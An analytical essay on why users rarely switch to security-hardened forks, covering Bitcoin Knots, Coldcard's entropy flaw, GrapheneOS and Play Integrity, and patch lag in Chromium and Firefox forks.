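Bitcoin Knots, the fork that gained the most users, did so over a different issue. It is a soft fork of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node. A node is a computer that checks every transaction against the rules and passes valid ones on. Bitcoin Core includes a wallet, but most Bitcoin owners don't run a node. Knots, maintained by the developer Luke Dashjr, offers more settings and stricter defaults for which transactions a node will pass on.

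In 2025 Core's developers decided to lift the default limit on how much data unrelated to payment a transaction could carry, and the change shipped that October in version 30. Opponents regarded such data as spam that every node operator would have to process. Many of them switched to Knots, which kept a tight limit. The estimates of how many depend heavily on the method:

| Date | What was measured | Knots share |
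|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Peers of BitMEX Research's own nodes | 6.2% |
| 5 October 2025 | Peers of BitMEX Research's own nodes | 10.4% |
| 5 October 2025 | Nodes found by a scanning tool that probably omits the Tor network | 9.0% |
| 26 November 2025 | Live peers listed by the site Bitnod.es | 8.4% |
| 23 February 2026 | Reachable nodes, two Knots builds in the top ten | 9.6% |

The June and October figures come from Blockchain.News' *Bitcoin Knots Share Jumps to 10.4% of BTC Node Peers* (2025). The June figure, 6.2%, is not a clean baseline because the dispute had already begun. In October, the research arm of the exchange BitMEX looked at two nodes with 124 peers each, so 10.4% is about 26 peers, and a chance difference of a few peers would move the share by a point or more. The November figure comes from Blockchain.News' *Bitcoin Knots Share Drops to 8.4% on Bitnod.es Data* (2025).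 The share had fallen since the start of that month.

The February figure is the sum of two lines in Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026), which covers 25,125 reachable nodes. Another 4.7% of nodes ran a build whose shortened label begins with "UAS", probably for "user-activated soft fork", a way for node operators to impose new rules. If that build also derives from Knots, the Knots share was about 14%.

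Node counts are also a poor measure of users, because one person can run many nodes. During the dispute, the pseudonymous Super Testnet argued in *Allegedly, 19% of the bitcoin network is now running knots* that someone had used duplicate nodes to inflate Knots's reported 19% share, and that the real share was about 12.3%. A reply objected that this wasn't proof without the nodes' network addresses, and that the dispute had brought in many new operators. Those addresses would have been hard to get, since Tor hides them and 65% of reachable nodes were on Tor in February 2026. In *Usage suggests Core has become less relevant than Knots*, rebroad (2026) reported seeing many more Knots nodes than Core nodes, but added that their own node favoured certain peers.

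Whatever the exact share, Knots multiplied its users without protecting anyone's coins any better. Node operators switched because they disagreed with a default setting in Core. Others who disliked the change could keep running an older version. In the Bitnodes top ten, Core versions 26 to 29 made up 34.6% of all nodes and version 30 made up 19.2%, although much of that gap must come from operators who neglected to update.

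The quarrel later created a security risk. A proposal, BIP-110, would have made temporary limits on such data a network rule instead of leaving the choice to each operator. By August 2026 a minority of supporters had a separate chain that had stalled, and Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, reported a plan to revive it without replay protection. Replay protection stops anyone from copying a payment from one chain to the other. Without it, a person who spends coins on one chain may also lose them on the other.

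### Bitcoin-only firmware and the Coldcard thefts

A hardware wallet is a device that keeps the keys offline and signs transactions itself, so malware on the owner's computer can't read the keys. Some makers offer a second version of the firmware, the device's built-in software, that handles only Bitcoin. BitBox, a Swiss brand, warns that removing the other features doesn't make the device immune to attack.

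Coinkite, a Canadian company, began shipping its Bitcoin-only Coldcard in 2018. The following year its larger rival SatoshiLabs released Bitcoin-only firmware for its Trezor devices (The Block, *SatoshiLabs releases bitcoin-only firmware for Trezor devices*). Trezor owners can now pick either version during set-up and switch later in the settings menu, so the hardened variant is an option inside the ordinary product and changing to it takes a few clicks.

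Hardware wallet makers do not seem to publish how many owners choose Bitcoin-only firmware, so the evidence is indirect. At the Swiss retailer Digitec, the Bitcoin-only BitBox02 ranked 16th in sales out of 167 products in the wallet category. Digital Money Box's *How Coinkite Defines Cypherpunk Bitcoin Security* calls Coinkite the third-biggest maker of hardware wallets, with fewer than 20 employees. A retailer's ranking does not cover other shops or Trezor owners who change the firmware themselves, but the buyers of these devices paid for them because they do less.

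In late July 2026 thieves emptied many wallets because the devices that created their recovery phrases had used too little randomness. Attackers could therefore guess the phrases on their own computers without touching a device, as an earlier report in Fortune (2026) explained. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, put the early losses at more than 1,000 bitcoins, and by 10 August Fortune (2026) had reported losses of at least $100 million.

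Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) traces the flaw to a change that its developers made in 2021 to improve security. When they replaced their own cryptographic code with the library that Bitcoin Core uses, the part that creates recovery phrases began using a general-purpose random-number generator, inherited from another project, instead of the device's hardware generator. Reviewers had confirmed that the right code was present but had not checked that it was in use. A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite had an AI model review the firmware, and it found nothing serious. The company assumes that the attackers used AI too. Besides installing the corrected firmware, owners had to create a new phrase and move their money to it.

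The source code had been public throughout, but neither Coinkite nor its customers knew of the flaw, so this was not a lemons problem. Buyers had relied on the signs available to them, such as a small codebase, an offline device and a maker with a reputation for caution, but those signs misled them about the component that mattered most.

### What the losses changed

Large, personal losses seem to make some people choose safety. Coldcard's customers paid extra for a device that has fewer features and is more trouble to use than a phone app. But such losses haven't moved most users from an original to its safer variant. MetaMask grew nineteenfold in thirteen months without the protections that Rabby would later promote, during a boom in which its users had good reason to fear theft. Knots did take a visible share from its original, but it did so in a dispute over data.

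In both product lines, the established maker then added the protection. MetaMask turned on warnings for everyone, and Trezor put Bitcoin-only firmware in its set-up menu. This fits the explanation that originals absorb their rivals' best ideas, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Without counts of Rabby's users before and after MetaMask's change, nobody can tell whether the warnings brought users back, kept them from leaving, or reached people who never intended to leave.

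The wallets make incompatibility a less likely explanation for why users don't switch. Rabby connects to websites through the same "Ethereum" object as MetaMask, so a site built for one generally works with the other, and the same recovery phrase opens the same accounts in both. Websites still put MetaMask's name on the connection button, even though Rabby users lose almost no compatibility.

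## The view that compatibility holds users back, and the evidence from Android

Rabby's users gave up almost nothing when they left MetaMask, so we can't learn from wallets how much compatibility matters to people who would lose it by switching. Phones are a better test because a phone's operating system has to run every app its owner depends on, including banking, work and local bus apps, and work with the mobile network and payment terminals. On the compatibility view, many people would accept a safer system if all of that worked, and they stay with the original because some of it doesn't.

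### Network effects and the arithmetic of breakage

A product has a network effect when each user gains from other people using it. The effect can be direct, as it was for the people in the messaging interviews who stayed on WhatsApp because their contacts were there. It can also work through suppliers such as app developers, who write and test for the systems most people have. People buy phones that run the apps they want, so the leading system tends to stay in the lead.

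Android forks avoid the worst compatibility problems. Google publishes most of Android's code as the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), and a system built from that code can run ordinary Android apps without changes. But many apps also rely on Google Play Services to deliver notifications, draw maps or find the phone's location. Google licenses this proprietary package to phone makers and leaves it out of AOSP. On a fork without it, some apps lose a function and others do not start.

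Even a low failure rate can affect most users, because each of them depends on many apps. Suppose each app works on the fork with probability q, independently of the others, and a user depends on n apps. The chance that all n work is qⁿ. If 98% of apps work and each user depends on 40, that chance is about 45% (0.98⁴⁰), so more than half of users would find at least one app broken.

| Share of apps that work | Users of 20 apps who lose nothing | Users of 40 apps who lose nothing |
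|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 98% | 67% | 45% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% |

For nine in ten users of 40 apps to lose nothing, about 99.7% of apps would have to work.

The estimate that 45% of users would have no broken apps depends a good deal on the assumption that failures are independent. At 98% compatibility, a user with 40 apps has 0.8 broken apps on average. If all the failures fell on the same people, 98% of users would have no broken apps, and if they were spread as widely as possible, only 20% would have none. Real failures probably cluster, since apps tend to break for a few shared reasons, so the true share is probably above 45%.

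The formula also gives every app the same weight, although losing a banking app matters more than losing a game and may rule out the switch. In the rule for when to switch, that one app can make F, the yearly value of the lost features, larger than any plausible gain in safety. Some people carry two phones, one with the fork and one with the factory system for the apps that require it. They then pay for two phones, and the sensitive apps run on the one they trust less. Users also can't be sure when they switch which apps they will lose, because an app that works today may stop working after its next update.

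### From CyanogenMod to GrapheneOS

CyanogenMod, first released in July 2009, was for years the most popular replacement for the Android that came with a phone. People installed it to get newer versions of Android after the maker stopped providing them, to remove preinstalled apps, or to change settings the maker had fixed. It had at least 10 million users at one point, according to *LineageOS passes 500,000 active installs worldwide* (2017). Cyanogen Inc., the company behind it, shut down its operations at the end of 2016, and volunteers carried on the code under the name LineageOS. LineageOS had 515,000 active installations by February 2017 and passed a million less than three months after the shutdown, according to Android Central's *Lineage OS surpasses 1 million active installs*.

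The compatibility view can easily account for CyanogenMod's ten million users. Few apps in those years checked what system they were running on, and users could easily fool the ones that did. Phone makers also filled their phones with unwanted software and often stopped updating them within a year or two, so a replacement system offered many improvements that users could see.

CyanogenMod and LineageOS focus on features, so their popularity is poor evidence about whether security attracts users. In one respect they are less secure than the systems they replace, because their users normally leave the bootloader unlocked, which removes a basic protection. The hardened Android systems developed separately and on a much smaller scale.

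The evidence from Android begins with CopperheadOS, which the Canadian company Copperhead built from AOSP for a few Google phones. In 2018 the company and its main developer, Daniel Micay, parted after a dispute over who controlled the project. Micay continued the open-source work, which became GrapheneOS. Copperhead kept the old name, closed its source code, and put out its last release in September 2023.

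DivestOS tried to harden phones that others had abandoned. Its developer, known as Tavi, described it on a forum for free Android apps as "an aftermarket system for many devices", based on LineageOS with added security and privacy features. Tavi ended it in December 2024, ten years after the first release. CalyxOS, from the non-profit Calyx Institute, puts privacy first but keeps the bootloader locked. The institute paused releases in 2025 after a change of leadership and has since resumed them.

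| System | Main appeal | Phones covered | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyanogenMod | Features, longer updates | Many brands | Ended in December 2016 |
| LineageOS | Features, longer updates | Nearly 150 models for version 23.2 | Active |
| CopperheadOS | Hardening | Google phones | Ended in September 2023 |
| GrapheneOS | Hardening | 21 Google models | Active |
| DivestOS | Hardening for old phones | Many brands | Ended in December 2024 |
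| CalyxOS | Privacy | Google, Fairphone, SHIFTphone, some Motorola | Active after a pause |

None of these projects ended because of missing apps. CyanogenMod lost the company behind it, CopperheadOS lost its main developer, and DivestOS depended on one person.

### How many people use them

The published figures for LineageOS are inconsistent. Members of its team told a podcast in 2023 that about 1.5 million devices were running it, and 9to5Google noted that nobody had said how active those devices were. According to *The grim future for LineageOS and custom Android ROMs*, a discussion on the forum of the phone maker Purism, the project's statistics showed it on 1.2 million Samsung devices by November 2025. These were 30% of installations, which implies a total of about 4 million. Users later quoted figures of around a million from the statistics page.

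LineageOS is unlikely to have nearly tripled its users in two years and then lost three quarters of them in one. The count is only a rough measure of users. Each installation sends an anonymised device number, its model and its country, unless the owner opts out. Neowin's *LineageOS reaches over a million installations, adds more devices to its roster* reported that when the project passed its first million in 2017, the team cautioned that the number of installations might not match the number of devices. Any system built on LineageOS also sends these reports. About 74% of recent installations are unofficial builds, and two thirds of those in the United States are not phones. Most of these are copies of Waydroid, which runs Android apps on a Linux computer.

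Some of the reports were also false. In *Summertime Updates!* (Inhishonor and Johnson, 2026), the LineageOS developers said they had rewritten the statistics page and removed data that was "clearly spoofed or tampered". These changes probably explain much of the drop to a million. If that total is right, about 260,000 devices run official LineageOS builds, plus an unknown number whose owners opted out. Fewer than 21% of all installations run a version that still gets regular security updates.

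GrapheneOS counts the devices that download its updates. In 2025 a member of the project's forum gave an estimate of 250,000 users on official releases, linking to the project's post on X. In November 2025 the project put the number at nearly 400,000.

One enthusiast divided that newer figure, 400,000, by an estimate of at least 10 million Pixels (Google's own phones) in the United States and concluded that one Pixel owner in 25 ran GrapheneOS. That share is inflated because, as smiletolerantly (2025) objected, the 400,000 are spread over the whole world.

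A fairer comparison uses all Android phones. In *Narrative*, the market research firm TechInsights forecast that 4.7 billion smartphones would be in use in 2025, 81% of them Android. That makes about 3.8 billion Android phones, of which roughly one in 9,500 runs GrapheneOS. The share was much higher in a readers' poll published on 4 December 2026 in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security* (Simons, 2026), where 33% of 618 voters said they already used GrapheneOS and another 48% said they would love to. These voters had opened an article about GrapheneOS and chosen to vote, so they differ greatly from phone owners in general.

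GrapheneOS's rise from 250,000 to nearly 400,000 within a year is large for a hardened fork. It doesn't by itself support the compatibility view, because GrapheneOS had no comparable count from before it could run Google's apps.

### Locked bootloaders

To install a fork, a phone's owner has to unlock the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. A locked bootloader starts only systems with a trusted cryptographic signature, so malware that has altered the system can't survive a restart unnoticed. Unlocking it erases the phone, and the owner then copies the new system over. A careful owner would finally lock the bootloader again so that it accepts only the fork's signature.

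Google's Pixels let users relock the bootloader after installing another operating system, and GrapheneOS includes this step in its installation. LineageOS does not officially support it. *LineageOS review*, from the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), describes repeated failed attempts to relock a test phone. The testers traced the problem to a key that the bootloader needs but LineageOS does not ship. They liked the system otherwise, but called the unlocked bootloader "a severe security drawback".

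Phone makers decide whether owners may unlock the bootloader, and several have become stricter. Samsung has blocked unlocking on all phones running version 8 or later of One UI, its edition of Android. In a post on the Purism forum, amosbatto (2025) estimated that new policies at Samsung, Xiaomi, Realme and ASUS would cut the world smartphone market share of brands open to LineageOS from 42.5% to 7%. The estimate counts whole brands, including many models that never ran LineageOS, so the number of usable phones will fall by a smaller proportion. Phones that already run a fork keep working, but new buyers will have fewer phones to choose from, and people who want a fork but own a phone that can't be unlocked now have to buy another one.

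GrapheneOS has lost nothing directly, since it never supported those brands. Its own requirements are stricter still. In November 2026, GrapheneOS's *Releases* listed models from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a, and the project drops a model when Google stops supplying security patches for it. Needing a recent Google phone is therefore a bigger obstacle to using GrapheneOS than the bootloader is.

### Play Integrity and the banks

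An owner with a suitable phone and a working installation may still find that an app refuses to run. Many apps use Play Integrity, Google's attestation service, to check the phone before they allow a login or a payment. (Its predecessor was called SafetyNet.) The check works like this:

1. The app asks Google Play Services on the phone for a verdict and supplies a value unique to this request, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
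2. Play Services collects evidence about the phone. On recent models this includes a statement from the phone's secure hardware about whether the bootloader is locked and whose signature the operating system carries.
3. Google's servers compare the evidence with the systems that Google has certified and return an encrypted verdict.
4. The app's own server reads the verdict and decides whether to continue, restrict the account or refuse.

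The verdict has three levels. "Basic" is easy to meet. "Device" requires a system that Google has certified, and "strong" adds hardware proof and, on newer versions of Android, a security update from within the past year. LineageOS normally fails the device level because its bootloader is unlocked. GrapheneOS has a locked bootloader, and the hardware confirms that nobody has altered the system, but it still fails because GrapheneOS signs the system itself and Google has not certified it.

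How many apps require a phone to pass attestation is less clear than complaints online suggest. FSFE tested LineageOS 23 on its own, in a build that includes microG (a free replacement for Google Play Services), and with microG added as an ordinary app. With microG present, attestation failed as expected, yet most of the banking apps ran. Apps from online-only banks caused more problems than those from traditional banks, and the testers still described the overall situation as far from satisfying. Some transit and delivery apps ran normally, while others never finished loading.

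These results suggest that missing Google functions caused most of the breakage and attestation only some of it. Without microG, apps built on Google Maps showed no map or failed to start, and non-free messaging apps gave no notifications. With microG, both kinds of app usually worked. But FSFE tested a sample of typical apps on one system in one region, and a developer can change an app's server policy at any time.

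Former users of replacement systems often say they returned to the factory version because apps refused to run. Several describe hiding their modifications from SafetyNet for years until Google made this too difficult. Others left because their new phones came with less unwanted software and many years of updates, so they no longer needed a fork. Compatibility doesn't explain these departures well. Google's checks became stricter and factory phones improved over the same years, so the falling interest in LineageOS doesn't show which change mattered more.

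Google's security case for attestation is reasonable. A bank can't see whether its server is connected to a customer's phone, a thief's modified copy of the bank's app, or one of a thousand simulated phones on a fraudster's computer. Malware with full control of the operating system can read what the customer types and change the payee. A certified system has passed Google's tests, while an unknown one might have been built by anyone, including a criminal who calls it hardened. Fake wallets pose a similar problem, and the bank usually bears the loss.

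GrapheneOS's developers reply that the device level tests whether a phone has Google's approval, which reveals little about how safe it is. A certified phone whose maker stopped patching it years ago can pass, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS can't. They point out that a bank can instead use a standard Android function to query the phone's secure hardware without Google's verdict. The response includes the fingerprint of the key that signed the system, so the bank could accept GrapheneOS's key alongside phone makers' keys. The developers argue that Google's refusal to certify GrapheneOS mainly protects Google's business, because certification comes with a licence that requires phone makers to install Google's apps with special privileges.

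The reply is strong on old phones, though less so since Google began requiring recent patches at the strong level. It is weaker on what a bank would gain. Someone has to decide which systems belong on an approved list, and few banks want that job. At one phone in 9,500, a bank with a million Android customers would have about 105 on GrapheneOS, or more if its customers are technically minded. Adding the key might take a developer a day, but the bank would also have to review the system, support it and explain the decision if something went wrong. The bank does better by refusing, and each refusal helps keep the number of GrapheneOS customers small. This network effect operates however good the fork's security is.

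### Google's control of the source code

Forks also depend on Google for the code itself. In November 2025, Google announced that it would publish updates to AOSP twice a year instead of quarterly. heise online's *LineageOS 23.2 brings Material 3 Expressive and new release rhythm* reported that LineageOS moved to a six-month release cycle in response. New features and ordinary bug fixes now reach its users later, though Digitec noted that Google still publishes security bulletins monthly.

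Inhishonor and Johnson write that Google has bundled most patches into quarterly releases since Android 16, so the bulletins contain less than they used to. LineageOS tests and merges each month's patches for its three newest versions and backports them by hand to older ones. Its developers say they can't promise even partial security for the oldest versions. Phone makers receive many fixes privately before Google publishes them, so a fork without a manufacturer as a partner starts on them later, which adds to its patch lag.

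In September 2026 Google went a step further. GrapheneOS (2026) reported on Mastodon that Android 17 QPR1, a quarterly update, was the first release since Android 3 (Honeycomb) to give app developers new functions whose source code Google had not published. Only Google's own Pixel system had the functions, so other phone makers also had to do without them. An app that needed one would fail on GrapheneOS, even on a Pixel phone.

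For now the damage is probably small, because few developers will build an app around functions that most Android phones lack. If Google made a habit of this, forks would fall behind however skilled their developers were at rebasing, because there would be no code to import. *GrapheneOS just confirmed its first supported non-Pixel phone* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the project has also criticised Google for a new manual process for obtaining the source code of Pixel drivers, the software that runs a phone's individual components.

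GrapheneOS had trouble supporting even one of the newest Pixels, the Pixel 11, because of memory tagging. This protection attaches a label to each block of memory and stops a program that uses the wrong label. In early December 2026 support was still "launching soon", more than three months after Google announced the phone.

### Google Play in a sandbox

GrapheneOS restored many of the missing functions without giving Google's software control of the phone. On an ordinary Android phone, Play Services is part of the system and holds powerful permissions that the owner can't fully withdraw, which is one reason it can supply notifications and location to other apps. GrapheneOS ships without it, but since 2021 owners have been able to install Google's unmodified Play Services and Play Store as ordinary apps.

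An ordinary app runs in Android's standard sandbox, where it can reach only its own files and whatever the owner permits. Google's programs, such as Play Services, were not written to run there and would crash when the system refused a privileged request. GrapheneOS therefore adds a compatibility layer that either carries out an unprivileged equivalent of the request or returns a harmless result, so the program keeps running.

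The owner can also install Google's apps in one user profile and leave them out of the others. One GrapheneOS user on the Purism forum described keeping four profiles, for administration, work, Google's apps and private use, none of which could read another's files. But another member pointed out that any app with internet access can still send its maker what it sees inside its own sandbox. Android's developers designed the sandbox to contain apps, not to make them trustworthy.

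On GrapheneOS, sandboxed Play supports notifications, in-app purchases, Android Auto (which connects a phone to a car's screen) and most apps that depend on Play Services. It runs Google's own code, so the functions that apps call are there, whereas microG has to reimplement each one. FSFE found a similar limit when it installed microG as an ordinary app on LineageOS. Users could select microG as the source of location data, but it provided none because only a privileged system app can register for that role.

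Sandboxed Play can't get a passing verdict from Google, so contactless payment through Google Wallet doesn't work, and neither do apps that require a device-level verdict. Other gaps have no obvious pattern. One user of both systems found that eBay's app worked on LineageOS but not on GrapheneOS, although only GrapheneOS was running Google's own code.

The remaining breakage is rare but concentrated in payments, where users least want it. If 99% of apps work, a third of users with 40 apps still have at least one that doesn't, and for many of them that app involves money. On the compatibility view, this is why GrapheneOS has not reached a mass audience. The view's weakness is that other barriers remain too. A user still has to buy a particular phone, erase it and install an operating system from a computer, which most people would not attempt even if every app worked.

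### The Motorola partnership

One of those barriers is about to disappear. Early in 2026 Motorola and GrapheneOS announced plans to work together on phones that meet the project's requirements. Keverenge lists the main requirements as hardware memory tagging, closer integration of the secure chip that protects a phone's keys, and seven years of proper updates. The first model is the Signature 27, which Slashdot's *Motorola's Ultra Premium Smartphone Is Its First With GrapheneOS Support* (2026) listed at $1,600.

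Motorola launched the Signature 27 a couple of months earlier than planned, but owners can't run GrapheneOS on it yet. Sharma (2026) reported on 30 November, in *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch*, that the phone still needs firmware and software updates from Motorola and that the GrapheneOS developers are keeping to their original date of 2027.

In August, GrapheneOS explained why it was starting with Motorola's most expensive phones. It said that Qualcomm, which makes the chips in many Android phones, builds its best security features into its most expensive chips, and that Motorola would have to pay Qualcomm for longer updates on cheaper models. One GrapheneOS developer, who posts as strcat, expects the partnership to give the project much more access to the phone's firmware code than Pixels did, along with the chance to harden the layers beneath the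 operating system.

The Motorola partnership is a limited test of the compatibility view. Motorola won't ship the phones with GrapheneOS installed, according to Ars Technica's *Motorola's GrapheneOS phones will launch in 2027 priced higher than Pixels* (2026). Buyers will unlock an ordinary retail phone and install the system themselves, as ChannelNews' *Motorola’s First GrapheneOS Phones To Cost More Than Google Pixels* describes. Nothing announced so far would make Play Integrity accept GrapheneOS on these phones, so the same payment apps should fail on them as on a Pixel running GrapheneOS.

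The price narrows the test further. The cheapest Pixel 11 costs $900, which is $700 less than the Signature 27, and GrapheneOS also runs on older, cheaper Pixels. The people most likely to pay extra are those who want GrapheneOS but refuse to buy Google hardware, and many of them may be critics of the company.

If the number of GrapheneOS devices receiving updates rises steeply in 2027 and Motorola phones account for the rise, then dependence on one manufacturer had been holding users back. A small rise would be little evidence for or against the compatibility view, because payment apps, installation and price would all remain as barriers, and it would be unclear which of them was responsible. A decision by several large banks to accept GrapheneOS's key would be a much better test, since it would change the apps and nothing else.

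## The view that small teams cannot keep pace, and the evidence from browsers

Even if every app ran on GrapheneOS, its developers would still have to merge Google's changes to Android for as long as the project lasted. Every soft fork requires this work, and some people think it is why hardened forks fail. They argue that the original's developers publish security fixes faster than a few volunteers can merge them, so people who switch to a fork for safety end up less safe than those who stay.

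Browsers are hard for a small team to maintain because they contain millions of lines of code, their developers change them daily, and they run code written by strangers on almost every page. Nearly all browser forks start from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, or from Mozilla's Firefox.

### One update of a browser fork

Dapena (2024), in *Maintaining Chromium downstream*, describes two ways to bring a fork up to date. Developers who merge take in all of the original's changes and resolve all the conflicts in one step. Those who rebase resolve conflicts patch by patch, so each one is smaller. With either method, frequent updates are smaller but force the fork's developers to adapt to every intermediate stage of a redesign.

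The most detailed public account of the work comes from Vivaldi, a Chromium fork that competes on features. In *Faster Chrome releases in M114+*, Souders (2023) told developers that Google would shorten the time between branching a new version and releasing it. Yngve Pettersen of Vivaldi replied that the company would lose most of a week because of the change, and explained why.

Vivaldi had changed 1,444 of Chromium's files in about 600 commits. In a typical update, about one in ten of those files conflicted. The update under way that April had 185 conflicted files, which took three and a half days to resolve. Changing the product name in Chromium's menus and translations had caused so many conflicts that Vivaldi's developers built a separate system to override the text.

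Next the code had to compile. More than 150 files usually failed at first, and the developers needed about two days to get the code to compile on Windows, another day for Mac and Linux, and a couple more each for Android and iOS. Even then, the program might not run. In April 2023 a change to Chromium's extension system stopped Vivaldi's window from opening. Finding and fixing such faults usually took another two to three weeks.

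Finally, the developers publish the program, signed with their own key so that the operating system and the updater can check where it came from. For Chromium 112, Pettersen's team started work on 27 February 2023 and published its first test version on 22 March, ten days before Google's final release.

Security updates between major versions are less work, because they change little code and most of the fork's patches still apply. The developers mainly have to build, test, sign and publish each update, but they have to do it within days and can't choose when.

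### What a few days' delay costs

If the original's developers publish security fixes every seven days and the fork ships them three days later, the fork's users have a browser with flaws that anyone can look up for three days out of seven, or about 43% of the time. In general, if fixes appear every P days and the fork ships them L days late, its users are exposed for L/P of the time, or all of the time once L reaches P.

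| Patch lag | Exposed if fixes come weekly | Exposed if fixes come twice a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 29% |
| 2 days | 29% | 57% |
| 3 days | 43% | 86% |
| 5 days | 71% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that every update fixes at least one flaw worth attacking, and it counts only the exposure that the fork adds. Chrome's own users are exposed too. Fixes in Chromium's public code typically take weeks to reach them, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), although developers copy severe ones straight into the current release. Many people then put off restarting the browser. A fork's users must also wait for the fork to release the fixes.

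Hardening can make up for some delay. Take the rate of successful attacks through unpublished flaws as 1, and suppose that attacks through published flaws come at r times that rate while a user is exposed to them. A fork that blocks a share h of all attacks and leaves its users exposed for a share e of the time is safer than the original if

**(1 − h) × (1 + r × e) < 1**

If flaws are equally dangerous before and after publication, a fork that ships fixes three days late has to block more than 30% of attacks to be safer than the original. If flaws are five times as dangerous once published, it has to block more than 68%. A one-day lag lowers these thresholds to 12.5% and 42%. A fork that improves only privacy blocks no additional attacks, so any lag makes it less safe than the original.

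### How late the forks are

In 2022 Brave, the company behind the Chromium fork of the same name, committed to publishing a release within 24 hours of each Chromium update. It now comes close. Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes* (2026) shows Chromium 156 reaching Brave's desktop browser on 22 October and Chromium 158 on 18 November. If Chrome kept to Google's schedule, it got these versions on 20 October and 17 November, two days and one day before Brave. Brave's Android users waited a week for version 156 and two days each for versions 157 and 158.

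The pattern is similar for emergency fixes. In March 2026 Google released fixes for two zero-days, flaws that became known before a fix existed, but one fix was incomplete. Google corrected it on 13 March, and Enginsight's *Notfall-Update für Chrome stopft zwei 0-Day-Lücken* (2026) reports that Brave and Microsoft's Edge followed a day later. Vivaldi was already safe because it uses an older, longer-supported version of Chromium, for which Google's first fix was complete. Opera had not yet shipped a fix.

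A forum member at Privacy Guides, a site that recommends privacy software, compared when Firefox and two of its forks released the last twenty security fixes, in the thread *LibreWolf (Firefox-Based Browser)*. LibreWolf, a volunteer fork with stricter settings, was 1.7 days behind Firefox on average. Mullvad Browser, which a VPN company makes with the Tor Project, was 1.3 days behind. If Firefox fixes came weekly, LibreWolf's users would be exposed about 24% of the time and Mullvad's about 19%.

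An average like this can obscure a long delay. Firefox 145 came out on 11 November 2025 with fixes for nine high-severity flaws. LibreWolf's developers switched to the new version the next day, but their build failed, and five days later nobody had committed a fix for the build, according to a complaint in *LibreWolf (Firefox-Based Browser)* (2025).

Large companies can be far slower than that. *Aftershock* (2026) traced security fixes from the Linux kernel to Google's Pixel phones and found a median delay of 181 days among the fixes that arrived. Most of the delay came after the fixes had reached Google's own Android version of the kernel. An anonymous commenter in *How far behind is each major Chromium browser?* reported that Samsung's browser stays on one Chromium version for months and was on version 136 when Chrome was on about 148. That is weak evidence, and Samsung may have been copying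 individual fixes from newer versions.

Forks that update often can still lag behind the original. Zhu and colleagues found 414 forks that had pulled in changes from the original more than 1,000 times and still had an average delay of more than ten days. They also manually reviewed 153 cases in which a repository seemed to lack a security-related change made elsewhere in its fork family, and confirmed 83 as potential one-day vulnerabilities.

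Together, these measurements suggest that a fork's lag depends less on team size than on whether someone treats each update as urgent.

### Forks that removed a protection

A fork can also be less safe than the original, even if it is up to date, when its developers weaken something the original got right. The best-known case is Chromodo, a Chromium fork that the security company Comodo marketed as a way for users to improve their security. In 2016 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that Chromodo had turned off the same-origin policy, which stops one site from reading what a user has open on another. Without it, a malicious page could read the mail open in another tab.

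Comodo replied that the fault lay in an add-on, not in the browser, CIO New Zealand reported. But Comodo had bundled the add-on and turned it on by default. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, noted in *Comodo Chromodo browser with Ad Sanitizer does not enforce same origin policy* (2016) that Chromodo was also built on a Chromium version from the previous September that had known vulnerabilities. Removing the add-on would not fix those, so CERT/CC advised users to consider giving up the browser.

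LibreWolf's developers made a smaller mistake of the same kind. Firefox downloads lists from Mozilla that block known malicious add-ons and websites. A LibreWolf patch allowed only the lists its developers had approved, and a contributor pointed out in *LibreWolf (Firefox-Based Browser)* that several protective ones had been missing for months. Like Comodo's users, LibreWolf's users had no easy way to notice. The developers have since restored the lists.

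Forks that add features also add flaws that the original project's developers will never fix for them. In autumn 2026, Brave fixed a flaw in its Reader Mode and another in its AI assistant, Leo. The Leo flaw could have let an attacker approve the assistant's use of tools without the user's consent.

### More fixes, more often

The number of fixes and the speed of releases both jumped in 2026, after AI tools began finding many browser flaws. Mozilla fixed 17 to 31 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, 258 in all, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of those to one model from the AI company Anthropic and rates 180 of the 271 as high severity. Some of the bugs AI tools found had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years.

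Chrome went through the same change a little later. Google's release notes, reposted by the security company Mondoo (2026), list 29 security fixes in Chrome 146 in March and 429 in Chrome 149 in June. Chrome 149 and 150 together received 1,072, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The numbers have since fallen but remain high. A recent SecurityWeek headline reports 52 fixes in a single Chrome 156 update and 167 in Firefox 159.

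The same delay is more dangerous now that Google fixes bugs faster. The average number of published flaws open in a fork is the number of fixes per day multiplied by the lag in days. Over the roughly eight weeks covered by Chrome 149 and 150, Google fixed about 19 bugs a day, so a fork three days behind had about 57 published flaws open at any time. At the pace of the previous 23 versions, it would have had fewer than five. The danger has grown less than the number of open flaws, because browsers have several layers of defence and, as Mozilla points out, attackers usually have to combine several bugs to get through them.

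Google has also shortened its release cycle. It had shipped a new version every four weeks since 2021 and weekly security updates since 2023. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced that new versions would come every two weeks from Chrome 153 in September, and said that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave were also moving to faster cycles. Google is now testing two security releases a week. With two a week, a fork that still takes three days to catch up would leave its users exposed 86% of the time instead of 43%.

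Some forks avoid the two-week cycle by building on Extended Stable, a version of Chromium that Google supports for longer. But according to Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, Google updates Extended Stable every two weeks and the ordinary version every week. Unless Google makes an exception, as it does in emergencies, every other batch of fixes arrives a week late. The fork's users are then exposed to flaws already fixed in the ordinary version half the time, even if its developers add no delay, and 71% of the time if they add three days.

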